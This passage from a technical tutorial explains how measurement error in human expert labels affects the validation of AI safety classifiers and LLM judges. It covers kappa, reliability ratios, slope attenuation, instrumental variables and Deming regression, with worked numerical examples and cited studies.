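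A published reliability figure may describe one rater or the average of several. Tiwari's nine raters had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, and the paper also reports an ICC of 0.996 for the average of all nine. The Spearman–Brown formula converts 0.967 to 0.996. For a laboratory planning to use a single expert, the relevant figure is 0.967. Even that is very high for scoring open-ended text, and it comes from a single study of answers by a small, old model.

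With a fixed budget, it usually makes sense to label most responses once and a random subset twice. With 400 labels, the laboratory could score 400 responses once or 80 responses five times. When estimating the average score of all 10,000 responses, the first design has a standard error of about 0.56 points and the second about 1.15, because scores vary much more between responses than between experts scoring the same response. Having several experts score each response is worthwhile when the laboratory needs a good score for each one.

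### Yes-or-no labels: Cohen's kappa

With yes-or-no labels, the obvious measure is the share of responses on which two experts agree. Its weakness is that two people who mark nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time without reading carefully. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each expert handed out labels at random while keeping his or her own overall rate of "harmful".

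In a hypothetical example, two experts each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and their errors are independent given whether a response is truly harmful. The true rate of harmful responses is 10%. Both experts mark a response harmful in 0.10 × 0.90² + 0.90 × 0.05² = 8.3% of cases, and both mark it harmless in 0.10 × 0.10² + 0.90 × 0.95² = 81.3%. They agree on 89.7% of responses. Each expert marks 13.5% of responses harmful, so chance agreement is 0.135² + 0.865² = 76.6%. Kappa is (0.8965 − 0.7665)/(1 − 0.7665), or 0.56.

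Each of these experts is right 94.5% of the time, so a kappa of 0.56 doesn't mean they are mediocre. Kappa is low because harm is rare, which makes a fair share of the responses they mark as harmful false alarms. The same two experts would get a very different kappa on material where harm was much more common.

| True rate | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 0.23 |
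| 10% | 89.7% | 76.6% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 86.3% | 50.1% | 0.72 |

Kappa, like the ICC, depends on the material being labeled. If two experts have equal error rates and make independent errors, kappa equals the reliability ratio of a yes-or-no label. When harm is rare, the true labels vary little, so the same error rates produce a lower kappa.

Kappa therefore can't be converted into an error rate without more information. A kappa of 0.56 could come from experts who are wrong 5.5% of the time when 10% of items are truly harmful, or from experts who are wrong about 13% of the time when 50% are. Estimating sensitivity and specificity from repeated labels requires more assumptions or more raters. The laboratory should publish the full table of paired labels along with kappa, so that others can at least see how often each expert said "harmful".

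Small samples make kappa imprecise. With 100 double-labelled responses, the kappa of 0.56 would have a standard error of about 0.13, so the estimate could easily fall between 0.3 and 0.8. Double labelling all 400 responses would halve the standard error.

Weighted kappa is for ordered categories and counts scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, works with any number of raters, even when some labels are missing.

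### Published agreement figures

Few published figures for expert agreement use the same statistic. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that clinicians who rated its models' responses in sensitive mental-health conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also depends on how often the clinicians called a response undesirable. At 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician called half of the responses undesirable, but 0.19 if each called a fifth undesirable.

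*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports a kappa of 0.54 between two human raters, close to the one in the worked example. Quite careful raters could get this kappa if the behaviour they were looking for was rare. The clinical study of responses to suicide risk found more agreement on referrals than on naming the danger, and some of that gap might reflect how common each feature was.

An unusually detailed measurement of disagreement between experts comes from law. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginner-level exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades fell within one point of the answer's mean grade.

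The range of 6.47 points overstates how much two graders typically disagree, because a range grows with the number of graders. If the grades for each answer roughly follow a bell curve, that range among 23 graders implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and two graders picked at random would differ by about 1.9 points on average. A difference of that size can still move a student from a pass to a fail, since the pass mark is 4.

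### Strict graders and noisy graders

Agreement can be low because the experts label erratically, or because they judge in much the same way but some are stricter than others. Collecting more labels per response reduces the effect of erratic labeling, while a clearer rubric or an adjustment for each expert addresses differences in strictness.

An agreement statistic alone can't separate random error from a difference in strictness. For example, two graders' scores might each have a variance of 2.5, with 2 from true differences between responses and 0.5 from random error. If the graders are equally strict, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.8. If one always scores 4 points higher than the other, alpha drops to about −0.3, which looks worse than random labelling, even though both graders rank the responses almost identically.

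Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, handle this with a statistical model of the scores. It assumes that each grade from 1 to 10 reflects a position on a continuous hidden scale, which a set of estimated cut-points divides into the ten grades. For a response written by one of two chatbots,

hidden score = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the chatbot.

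The model is *hierarchical* because the graders fall into two groups, humans and automated graders. It treats each grader's effect as a draw from a normal distribution for that group, with its own mean and variance:

effect of the grader ~ Normal(μ of the group, σ² of the group).

The difference between the two means estimates how much stricter automated graders are than humans in general, and each variance measures how much the graders within a group differ. The model also pulls the estimate for a grader with few labels towards the group mean, so a few harsh scores don't make that grader look like an outlier. Further terms can account for individual questions or for particular pairings of grader and chatbot. A term for pairings would detect differential error, such as a judge that scores responses from its own model family too highly.

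To find the source of a low alpha, Dubois and colleagues fit the model, subtract each grader's estimated effect, simulate the scores that would remain, and compute alpha again. In their example, alpha starts below zero and rises substantially after the adjustment, so most of the disagreement came from differences in how strict the graders were. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for alpha.

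All the paper's data are simulated, so the examples show that the method can find a pattern its designers put there. We don't yet know how well it works on real safety labels. With only three graders in a group, the data would provide little information about the spread within that group. The comparison between groups also uses the human scores as a form of ground truth, so if all the human graders are too lenient, an accurate classifier will appear too strict.

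### When more than one label is defensible

Experts can also disagree because the rubric allows more than one defensible answer, and a single expert may accept more than one of them. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They trace it to items that lack context and to vague definitions of properties such as toxicity.

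Most labelling forms use *forced choice*, which makes the expert pick one answer. A form can instead collect a *response set*, where the expert ticks every answer that could reasonably apply. Suppose that under forced choice, 60% of experts label a response "harmful" and 40% label it "harmless". This could happen if every expert accepts only one answer. It could also happen if 45% accept only "harmful", 25% accept only "harmless", and 30% accept both and pick one at random. The share of experts who consider "harmful" a reasonable label is 60% in the first case and 75% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice data cannot identify the response sets unless the instructions specify how to handle every unclear item.

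This affects the choice of judge because judges and humans may break ties differently. If a judge picks "toxic" whenever both labels fit and humans pick "not toxic", its agreement score will fall even though it accepts the same readings as the humans. A moderation team that wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic cares about the 75% figure.

The published version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, and reports that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small ranked first on a toxicity task under response sets but seventh under forced choice, which ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.

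The main weakness of this evidence is that the human response sets are simulated. The datasets contained only forced-choice human labels, so the researchers assumed a probability that a rater who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and tested different values. At 0.3, for example, 30% of raters who said "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers took the range of values from language models, which they could ask for both a forced choice and a full response set. The models' estimates varied widely, from 0.10 to 0.53 on the task of rating the fluency of summaries. The size of the ranking errors depends on whether human experts fall in the same range, which is unknown. The mathematical point about lost information does not depend on the simulation.

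The cheapest remedy is to tell experts in the instructions what to do when both answers are reasonable, for instance by adding a "maybe" option for those cases. If a laboratory already has a large set of forced-choice labels, it can collect both kinds of label for a small subset and use them to estimate how its experts choose between two reasonable answers. In the experiments, 100 items labelled both ways worked almost as well as full response sets.

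If only forced-choice labels exist, Guerdan and colleagues suggest using KL divergence to compare the distribution of the judge's answers over repeated runs with the distribution of human answers, which serves as the reference. This did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

### Spearman's limit on correlation

The reliability of the experts also limits how well any classifier can appear to do. Suppose the classifier's score is *C* = *T* + *u* and the expert's is *R* = *T* + *e*, where the errors *u* and *e* are unrelated to the true score and to each other. The only thing the two scores share is *T*, so their covariance is Var(*T*). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

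corr(*C*, *R*) = Var(*T*) / √[Var(*C*) Var(*R*)] = √(reliability of *C* × reliability of *R*).

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this result in 1904. If the experts have a reliability of 0.80 and the classifier 0.72, the correlation between their scores can be at most √(0.80 × 0.72), or 0.76, even if both measure the same thing. If they measure different things, the expected correlation is this limit multiplied by the correlation between the true quantities. An observed correlation of 0.60 would thus correspond to a correlation of 0.60/0.76, or 0.79, between the true quantities.

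A correlation of 0.70 may fall short of 1 mostly because of noise, even if the classifier is good. Averaging five experts per response would raise the limit to 0.83 without any change to the classifier. But noise does not explain every low correlation. The average of Tiwari's nine raters had almost no random error and the judges almost always repeated their scores, so the limit was close to 1. The correlations of 0.28 and 0.34 came from real differences between what the judges and the humans were scoring.

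The classifier's reliability is the hardest input to estimate. Rerunning the classifier measures only the noise between runs, so one that always gives the same text the same score would get a reliability of 1. The limit would then be √0.80, or 0.89, which is still valid but too generous because it ignores errors the classifier repeats every time. Rewording the responses without changing their meaning and scoring them again would expose some of those errors.

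Correlated errors can raise a correlation above the limit. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the experts' errors and the classifier's errors would raise the observed correlation from 0.76 to 0.88. An observed correlation above the limit is therefore a reason to look for shared mistakes, after checking that the reliabilities are not underestimated.

### Errors that experts share

Every method based on repeated labels estimates error from disagreement, so an error that all the experts make is counted as agreement. Suppose 20 of the 100 units of variance attributed to true scores actually come from a misleading instruction that affects all the experts in the same way. The ICC for one expert remains 0.80, but the real reliability is 80/125, or 0.64. With five experts, the ICC rises to 0.952 but the real reliability rises only to 0.76, and adding more experts could not raise it above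 0.80.

For yes-or-no labels, a panel's majority vote can be wrong more often than a single expert. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 responses are ordinary pharmacy information, which is harmless under the rubric, and each expert wrongly marks such a response as harmful 70% of the time. For simplicity, assume the experts label everything else correctly. Each expert is then wrong on 7% of all responses, but a majority vote of five experts is wrong on 8.4%, because voting makes a mistake more likely when most experts are likely to make it.

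In this example, a classifier could mark all 1,000 pharmacy responses as harmful and label the rest correctly. It would agree with each expert on 97% of the 10,000 responses, while two experts agree with each other on 95.8%. Its agreement is higher because it makes the experts' most common mistake every time. Someone could truthfully report that the classifier agrees with experts more than they agree with each other, even though it is wrong on 10% of responses and each expert is wrong on only 7%.

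A classifier may also agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other because it is more accurate than they are. In the earlier example of two experts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a perfect classifier would agree with each expert on 94.5% of responses, while the experts would agree with each other on 89.7%. Comparing these agreement rates alone therefore can't distinguish a perfect classifier from one that has learned the experts' recurring errors.

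Hardy's *All that Glitters* (2024) found a real case of this ambiguity in ratings of classroom teaching, where even trained human raters have very low reliability. The study compared human ratings with those of GPT models and of smaller models trained on human labels. By standard agreement measures, some of the trained models looked better than human. Part of this apparent success disappeared under further tests, including tests for bias and for whether the labels measured teaching quality at all. These tests revealed spurious correlations and racial biases in both models and humans. Hardy also estimated that human raters would become less reliable if they relied on the GPT ratings.

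Evidence about shared errors has to come from outside the panel. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond Agreement* that education projects rely too heavily on agreement between raters to decide which labels are good enough, and should give more weight to whether labels are valid and help students learn. In safety work, the laboratory could have a pharmacist with different training relabel a random sample of the medical responses, or run the code in responses that the experts called malicious. Both checks can also be wrong, but they are less likely to repeat the panel's errors.

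### The alternative annotator test

If experts disagree with one another, it is unfair to expect a classifier to match any one of them perfectly. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the *alternative annotator test* in 2025 to check whether a classifier could replace one expert on a panel. The test requires at least three experts to label the same items.

The test leaves out one expert at a time. For each response, it compares how well the classifier's label and the left-out expert's label match those of the remaining experts. It then calculates the share of responses on which the classifier does at least as well as the expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the classifier, so ties count toward both. The classifier beats that expert if its share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the classifier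 is. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the humans are experts. The classifier passes the test if it beats at least half of the experts.

Nagl and colleagues applied the test to legal grading. They selected 45 exam solutions, some written by people alone, some by people with AI help and some by models. Each solution received three blind reviews from a pool of five graders. The person who wrote the exam question also reviewed each solution, but the reliability analysis excluded those reviews because the question writer knew the intended answer. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation of 0.76 with the human grades and a kappa of 0.60. Of the six judges, two from different providers passed the test on the solutions written by people.

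The allowance can make the test very easy to pass when harm is rare. Suppose three experts each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, 10% of responses are truly harmful, and a useless classifier marks every response harmless. The classifier does at least as well as the left-out expert on 92.7% of responses, and the expert does at least as well as the classifier on 95.8%. The gap of about 3 points is well within the allowance of 20, so with 100 responses the classifier would nearly always pass. If half the responses were harmful, the gap would be 34 points and the classifier would fail. A laboratory using the test for safety labels should therefore run it on a balanced sample, or separately on the responses that most experts call harmful and those that most call harmless.

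## Fitting a straight line by ordinary least squares, and correcting its slope

A laboratory with numerical scores from both the classifier and the experts will often plot one against the other and fit a straight line. The usual method, *ordinary least squares*, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is meant to show how much the classifier's score rises when harmfulness rises by one point. If the expert scores on the horizontal axis contain random error, the fitted slope is too shallow, and the experts' reliability determines by how much.

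### Why the slope shrinks

To follow the usual notation for regression, write *X* for the expert's score and *Y* for the classifier's:

*X* = *T* + *u*

*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *v*

Here *T* is the true score, *u* is the expert's random error and *v* is the classifier's. The constants *a* and *b* allow the classifier's scale to differ from the expert's. We assume that both errors average zero and are unrelated to *T* and to each other. The laboratory wants to know *b*.

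The least-squares slope of *Y* on *X* is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of *X*. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in the slides for a course on measurement error, work out what this ratio approaches in a large sample. Start with the covariance:

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = Cov(*T* + *u*, *a* + *bT* + *v*) = *b* Var(*T*) + *b* Cov(*u*, *T*) + Cov(*T*, *v*) + Cov(*u*, *v*).

The last three terms are zero by assumption, which leaves *b* Var(*T*). The variance of *X* is Var(*T*) + Var(*u*), so

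slope → *b* × Var(*T*) / [Var(*T*) + Var(*u*)] = *b* × reliability ratio.

The expert's error appears in the denominator of the slope but not in the numerator. It spreads the points out horizontally without moving them up or down, which makes the fitted line flatter.

The main example uses the experts from the previous section, whose true scores have a variance of 100 and whose errors have a variance of 25. The classifier has *a* = 10, *b* = 0.6 and an error variance of 14. The expert scores average 40 and the classifier scores average 34. The laboratory would observe a variance of 125 for the expert scores (100 + 25), a variance of 50 for the classifier scores (0.36 × 100 + 14) and a covariance of 60 (0.6 × 100). The fitted slope is 60/125, or 0.48, which is the true slope of 0.6 multiplied by the expert scores' reliability of 0.80. The intercept is also wrong, at 14.8 instead of 10, because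 a least-squares line passes through the two averages.

Labelling more responses makes the slope estimate more precise but does not remove its bias. With 400 labelled responses, a 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from about 0.44 to 0.52. With 40,000, it would run from about 0.476 to 0.484, still centred on the wrong value.

A more flexible model has the same problem. Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters on 1,000 simulated points from the line *y* = 2*x*, after adding noise to the inputs. When the noise was as large as the spread of the true inputs, the network's predictions covered only about half the range they should have, as did those of a fitted straight line. Penalising large weights, a common way to reduce overfitting, made no difference. The simulation was designed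 for astronomers, but the same arithmetic applies in other fields.

Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls the shrinkage the "Iron Law of Econometrics". He cites a review of research on how much schooling raises earnings, in which the estimates were often 25% to 33% too low for this reason.

### Noise in the classifier's score

The formula for the slope does not include the classifier's error, *v*. If the variance of *v* rose from 14 to 64, the fitted slope would still tend to 0.48, because errors above and below the line would cancel out on average. The points would be more scattered around the line, though, so the laboratory would need more of them to estimate the slope with the same precision.

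This depends on *v* being unrelated to *T*, which cannot be true of the errors in a yes-or-no label. Suppose the laboratory asks whether longer prompts produce more harmful responses, and uses the classifier's flags as the outcome. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% at every prompt length, a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as a rise of 7.5. Hausman reports simulations of probit and logit, two standard models for yes-or-no outcomes, in which mislabelling as few as 2% of cases caused significant bias even in large samples.

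### Two false findings about a classifier

The fitted line can mislead a laboratory that reads it as a description of its classifier. In the example, a classifier that always returned the true score would have a slope of 0.8 when plotted against the expert scores. Responses that the expert scored at 80 have true scores that average 72, because the expert scored some of them too high. The classifier would therefore give them an average of 72, and the laboratory might wrongly report that it is too lenient on the worst responses.

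The second false finding is that the classifier is harsher on one of two chatbots. To check for this, an analyst might regress the classifier's score on the expert's score and an indicator of which chatbot wrote the response. The indicator contains no error, but Carroll and Ruppert show that noise in one predictor also biases the coefficient of any other predictor related to it. If the second chatbot's true scores are 20 points higher on average, the expert scores have a reliability of 0.80 within each chatbot, and the classifier's slope on the true score is 0.6, the analyst will find that the classifier scores the second chatbot (1 − 0.80) × 0.6 × 20 = 2.4 points higher at the same expert score. This gap looks exactly like differential error, but it comes entirely from noise in the expert scores, since the classifier treats the two chatbots identically.

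The fitted line still gives a valid test of whether the two scores are related at all, because the shrunken slope is zero when the true slope is zero. But as Carroll and Ruppert point out, the test needs more responses to detect a weak relationship.

### Two regressions that bracket the true slope

The laboratory can also regress the expert scores on the classifier scores. That slope is 60/50, or 1.2 expert points per classifier point. Its reciprocal is 1/1.2 = 0.833 classifier points per expert point, which is steeper than the true slope because the noisy variable on the horizontal axis is now the classifier's score.

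The true slope of 0.6 lies between 0.48 and 0.833. Hausman notes that economists have known since 1921 that the two regressions bracket the true slope, and that the lower figure divided by the higher equals *R*², the squared correlation between the two scores, which is 0.576 here. He adds that an *R*² of about 0.3 is common when economists compare people or firms at a single time, and the higher figure is then more than three times the lower.

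The bracket requires no estimate of reliability, only the assumption that the errors are unrelated to *T* and to each other. Both ends also have sampling error, so in a small calibration set the real uncertainty is wider than the bracket. Better expert labels raise the lower end. If the laboratory averaged five experts per response, the fitted slope would be 60/105, or 0.57, while the upper end would stay at 0.833. The laboratory would have to reduce the noise in the classifier to lower the upper end.

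The laboratory cannot tell from the variances and the covariance alone where in the bracket the true slope lies. That depends on how much of the scatter comes from each measure, which the laboratory must estimate from repeated labels or assume, as in Deming regression.

### Predicting a score or converting between scales

Suppose the classifier gives a new response a score of 46. At least three methods can convert this to a score on the expert's scale, and they give different results. The last column shows the typical error if the laboratory used each method to predict the score an expert would give each of its 10,000 responses.

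| Method | Calculation | Result | Typical error as a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True line | (46 − 10)/0.6 | 60 | 8.0 |
| Fitted line of classifier on expert, turned round | (46 − 14.8)/0.48 | 65 | 9.6 |
| Regression of expert on classifier | 40 + 1.2 × (46 − 34) | 54.4 | 7.3 |

Responses with a true score of 60 get an average of 46 from the classifier, so 60 is the right answer when the laboratory is converting one scale to the other. Responses that get a 46 from the classifier have an average expert score of 54.4, so 54.4 is the right answer when the laboratory wants to predict an expert's score for a particular response. The two differ because 46 is well above the classifier's average. Moderate true scores are more common than very high ones, so a response that gets a 46 is more often a moderate one that the classifier scored too high than a very harmful one that it scored too low.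 Fitting the familiar regression and solving for *X* gives 65, which is wrong for both purposes.

An ordinary least squares regression of expert scores on classifier scores needs no correction when it is used for prediction. The classifier's future scores will contain the same kind of noise as those in the calibration set, and the regression already allows for it by pulling each prediction towards the average. Correcting the slope would raise the typical prediction error from 7.3 to 8.0.

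This only holds within the same population. If the laboratory tests a new chatbot whose true scores average 60 instead of 40, the classifier's scores will average 46. Applying the prediction formula to each response gives an average of 54.4, although experts' scores would average 60. The formula understates how much worse the new chatbot is because it pulls every prediction towards the old average of 40. The true line gives the correct average because the classifier's random errors cancel out over many responses. A laboratory should therefore use the true line to report average scores for new models, and the prediction formula to choose individual responses for expert review.

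The slope of classifier on expert also depends on how the laboratory chose its calibration set. Using the classifier to pick extra responses from both ends of its scale changes this slope. It doesn't change the regression of expert on classifier, as long as a straight line describes the average expert score at each classifier score. If such a sample doubled the variance of the classifier scores from 50 to 100, the unweighted slope of classifier on expert would rise from 0.48 to about 0.61. Correcting it for the reliability in that sample would then give 0.70, which is too high because the uncorrected slope is already, by coincidence, close to the true one. With sampling weights, the laboratory would get 0.48 again, and the correction would work.

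### Dividing by the reliability ratio

Because the fitted slope tends to *b* times the reliability ratio, dividing the slope by that ratio recovers *b*: 0.48/0.80 = 0.6. The corrected intercept is 34 − 0.6 × 40 = 10. The laboratory can estimate the reliability from the double-labelled responses described in the previous section.

An error in the reliability estimate makes the corrected slope wrong too. An estimate of 0.75 would give a corrected slope of 0.64, and an estimate of 0.85 would give 0.56. A more serious mistake is to use the reliability of the wrong quantity. If each response had only one expert's score, an analyst who used 0.952, the reliability of the average of five experts' scores, would get a slope of 0.50 and remove only a small part of the bias.

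The reliability estimate also has to come from material similar to the data used to fit the line. In the earlier batch of borderline responses, where the experts' reliability was 0.50, the fitted slope would be 0.30, compared with 0.48 in the full set, although neither the classifier nor the experts had changed. Dividing each slope by the experts' reliability on the same set gives 0.6 in both cases.

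To use an error variance from one batch to correct the slope in another, the laboratory needs the experts' errors to be about equally large at all levels of harmfulness. This assumption often fails near the ends of a 0 to 100 scale, where scores have little room to spread. Carroll and Ruppert suggest plotting the standard deviation of each item's repeated measurements against their mean. They mention a common rule of thumb, which is to accept the assumption if the largest typical standard deviation is less than twice the smallest.

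Repeated labels reveal only random error. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* advises a sensitivity analysis for any correction based on an imperfect reference, such as the more careful but still fallible diet records used to correct food questionnaires in nutrition research. A laboratory could do the same by publishing the uncorrected slope alongside slopes corrected for a range of plausible reliabilities.

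### A second expert as an instrument

The other repair uses a second expert's score directly. Write *X*₁ = *T* + *u*₁ for the first expert and *X*₂ = *T* + *u*₂ for the second, and calculate

slope = Cov(*X*₂, *Y*) / Cov(*X*₂, *X*₁).

If the second expert's errors are unrelated to those of the first expert and the classifier, the numerator is *b* Var(*T*), or 60, and the denominator is Var(*T*), or 100, so the ratio is 0.6. The two experts' scores vary together only because of *T*, so using their covariance in place of the variance of *X*₁ removes the first expert's noise from the denominator. The second expert's score is an *instrumental variable*, or instrument, which Hausman describes as a variable correlated with the true value but not with the errors.

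The two repairs are closely related, since Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂)/Var(*X*₁) is an estimate of the first expert's reliability. But the instrument works under weaker assumptions, because the second expert may be noisier or stricter than the first, or use a different scale. If the second expert's scores were all multiplied by 1.5, both covariances would also be multiplied by 1.5 and the ratio would stay at 0.6. The first expert's scale still matters because it defines the units of the slope.

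This estimate is less precise than the biased one, but its 95% interval is centred on the right value. With 100 double-labelled responses, the standard error would be about 0.054 and the interval would be wide, roughly 0.49 to 0.71.

Hausman warns about *weak instruments*, which explain little of the variation in the noisy variable. A second expert who scored almost at random would be a weak instrument. With a weak instrument, the denominator of the estimate is close to zero, so small chance variations in the denominator change the estimate a lot, and the usual standard errors can understate the uncertainty. Hausman describes a check he developed with Jinyong Hahn, which repeats the instrumental estimate with the regression reversed and compares the two results. With only one instrument the results agree automatically, so a laboratory would need a third expert to use the check.

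The independence assumptions are stricter than they may look, especially for yes-or-no labels. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) sets out a method for two fallible human coders that requires their mistakes to be independent and the text to influence their labels only through the true label, so a coder's chance of a mistake can't depend on the content of the text. In safety work it usually does, because a sarcastic threat or a half-finished recipe is harder to judge than a plain refusal, and two experts are likely to misjudge the same responses.

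Errors shared by the experts bias both corrections in the same way. In the earlier case, 20 of the 100 units of apparent true variance came from a misleading instruction that affected every expert. If the classifier does not make the same mistake, its covariance with each expert's score is 0.6 × 80, or 48. The instrumental-variable estimate is then 48/100, and the reliability-corrected estimate is (48/125)/0.80. Both equal 0.48, compared with a true slope of 0.6.

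### When the classifier and the expert make the same errors

The expert's error makes the slope too shallow, but the slope is pushed upwards if the classifier and the expert tend to err in the same direction on the same responses. Suppose that in the main example their errors have a covariance of 10, a correlation of about 0.53. The term Cov(*u*, *v*) in the derivation is then 10 rather than zero, and the observed covariance rises from 60 to 70. The fitted slope is 70/125, or 0.56, and dividing it by the reliability of 0.80 gives 0.70.

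The correction has made the estimate of the slope worse, increasing its error from 0.04 to 0.10. The laboratory could not detect this from the double labels, because the two experts' disagreements with each other would look the same as before. The bracket is also no longer guaranteed to contain the true slope of 0.6. With a covariance of 10 it runs from 0.56 to 0.71 and still contains the true slope, but with a covariance of 16 it would run from 0.61 to 0.66 and exclude it.

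A second expert can help if their errors are unrelated to those of the classifier and the first expert. The second expert's score then still has a covariance of 60 with the classifier's, and using it as an instrument gives a slope of 60/100, or 0.6, even though the first expert's errors overlap with the classifier's. If the second expert's errors also have a covariance of 10 with the classifier's, this method gives 0.70 as well.

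Showing labellers the classifier's output is an obvious source of such overlap. In a preregistered experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed the distribution of the labels. These workers were no faster but reported more confidence. Language models scored significantly higher when evaluated against these labels. If only some of a laboratory's experts saw the classifier's score, the laboratory should use the other experts' labels as the instrument.

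The problem can also arise when one model supplies both variables in a regression. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) studied which features of an interview answer predict how much it contributes to a study's findings. GPT-5.4 rated 16,940 answers on both their contribution and features such as clarity. Clarity had no detectable effect. To check whether noise in the ratings had hidden an effect, the researchers used *simulation extrapolation* (SIMEX), which adds further noise in known amounts, records how the coefficients change and extrapolates back to zero noise. (In the main example, adding 25 units of variance to the expert scores would lower the slope from 0.48 to 0.40, and adding 50 would lower it to 0.34. Extrapolating back to zero noise gives 0.60.) The result for clarity did not change.

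That is a sensible check against attenuation, and few studies that use language-model judges report one. But standard SIMEX assumes that errors in the features and the outcome are uncorrelated, and here they may be correlated because the same model rated both from the same text.

### Correcting towards noisy human labels

Several recent methods for correcting analyses that use cheap automated labels aim to recover the results that the analyses would have given if humans had labelled everything. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) argues that this is the wrong aim when the human labels are noisy.

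Researchers use language models to label features of television ads, such as whether an ad tells a story, and then use the labels to predict an outcome. An earlier version of the work, *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance* (Overgoor, Knight and Bart, 2025), based its outcome on quality ratings from a panel of more than 500 consumers. The human and automated labels are therefore alternative predictors of a third quantity, whereas in the main example the classifier's score was the outcome. Noise in the human label attenuates the slope in the same way, because that label is again on the right-hand side of the regression.

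Suppose the true effect of a feature on ad quality is 1.0. Human labels with a reliability of 0.60 would give an estimate of 0.60, and automated labels with a reliability of 0.70 on the same scale would give 0.70. A method that corrects the automated estimate towards the human one would move it from 0.70 to 0.60, further from the truth. The human estimate equals the true effect multiplied by the human labels' reliability, so collecting more human labels of the same kind would only make the corrected estimate vary less around 0.60.

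The paper confirms this result in a simulation. It also introduces a dataset of 10,489 nationally aired ads with 14,164 human annotations. On these ads, it reports that the uncorrected automated labels sometimes gave estimates closer to a reliability-adjusted benchmark than the human labels did, mostly for the features on which human raters disagreed most. These cases were hard to identify from standard validation figures.

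The simulation supports the algebra, which is not in much doubt. The evidence from real ads is weaker, since nobody knows the true effects and the benchmark is a human estimate adjusted for reliability. If the raters share a misunderstanding of what counts as a story, the benchmark is wrong too. Automated labels also come closer only sometimes, which doesn't justify skipping the human labels. In the earlier version, Overgoor and colleagues found that unmodified language models labelled some features so badly that the estimated effects could be significant in the opposite direction to those from human labels. They considered a model trained on their human annotations a success because it brought the estimates back into line with the human ones, although they also noted that disagreement among annotators hid some effects.

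*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* proposes an instrumental estimator that uses a second rater much as described above. It needs ads with two independent human ratings and a measured outcome. It recovers the true effect if the raters' errors are independent and the second rating is related to the outcome only through the feature itself. The second condition would fail if, for instance, raters were more inclined to see a story in ads they enjoyed, since the consumers on the panel would probably enjoy the same ads.

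Double ratings are expensive, and the collection has relatively few. If every ad has at least one annotation, at most 3,675 of the 10,489 ads can have a second. When raters are less reliable, their ratings make weaker instruments, so more ads need two ratings. The paper acknowledges that correction matters most, and is hardest to carry out, for the features on which human raters are least reliable.

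## Fitting a line that allows for error in both measures

The method in the previous section fits a line as though the expert scores were exact, then corrects its slope. *Deming regression* allows for error in both scores from the start. Clinical chemists often use it to compare two ways of measuring the same substance when neither is exact. The laboratory has to specify how noisy the classifier's scores are relative to the experts' scores, and a bad choice can leave the slope further from the truth than no correction would.

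### What Deming regression minimises

As before, *X* = *T* + *u* is the expert's score and *Y* = *a* + *bT* + *v* is the classifier's. The *error-variance ratio* is

δ = Var(*v*) / Var(*u*),

which is 14/25, or 0.56, in the main example. Deming regression estimates a true score *t* for every response along with the line. It chooses the line and the true scores that minimise

Σ [(*X* − *t*)² / Var(*u*) + (*Y* − *a* − *bt*)² / Var(*v*)].

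The first term is the squared error in the expert's score, and the second is the squared error in the classifier's. Each term gets less weight when its measure is noisier. Only the ratio of the two variances, δ, affects which line fits best, so the laboratory doesn't need to know the variances themselves.

If the expert scores a response at 60 and the classifier scores it at 40, the classifier's score is 6 points below the true line, which gives 46 for a true score of 60. Ordinary least squares would attribute the whole gap to classifier error. Deming regression estimates a true score of 56.1, for which the line gives 43.7. It therefore treats the expert's score as 3.9 points too high and the classifier's as 3.7 points too low.

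The best slope has an exact formula, which Fontanari and Santos (2026), in *The Same Problem by Different Names*, write in an equivalent form:

slope = {*D* + √[*D*² + 4δ Cov(*X*, *Y*)²]} / [2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)], where *D* = Var(*Y*) − δ Var(*X*).

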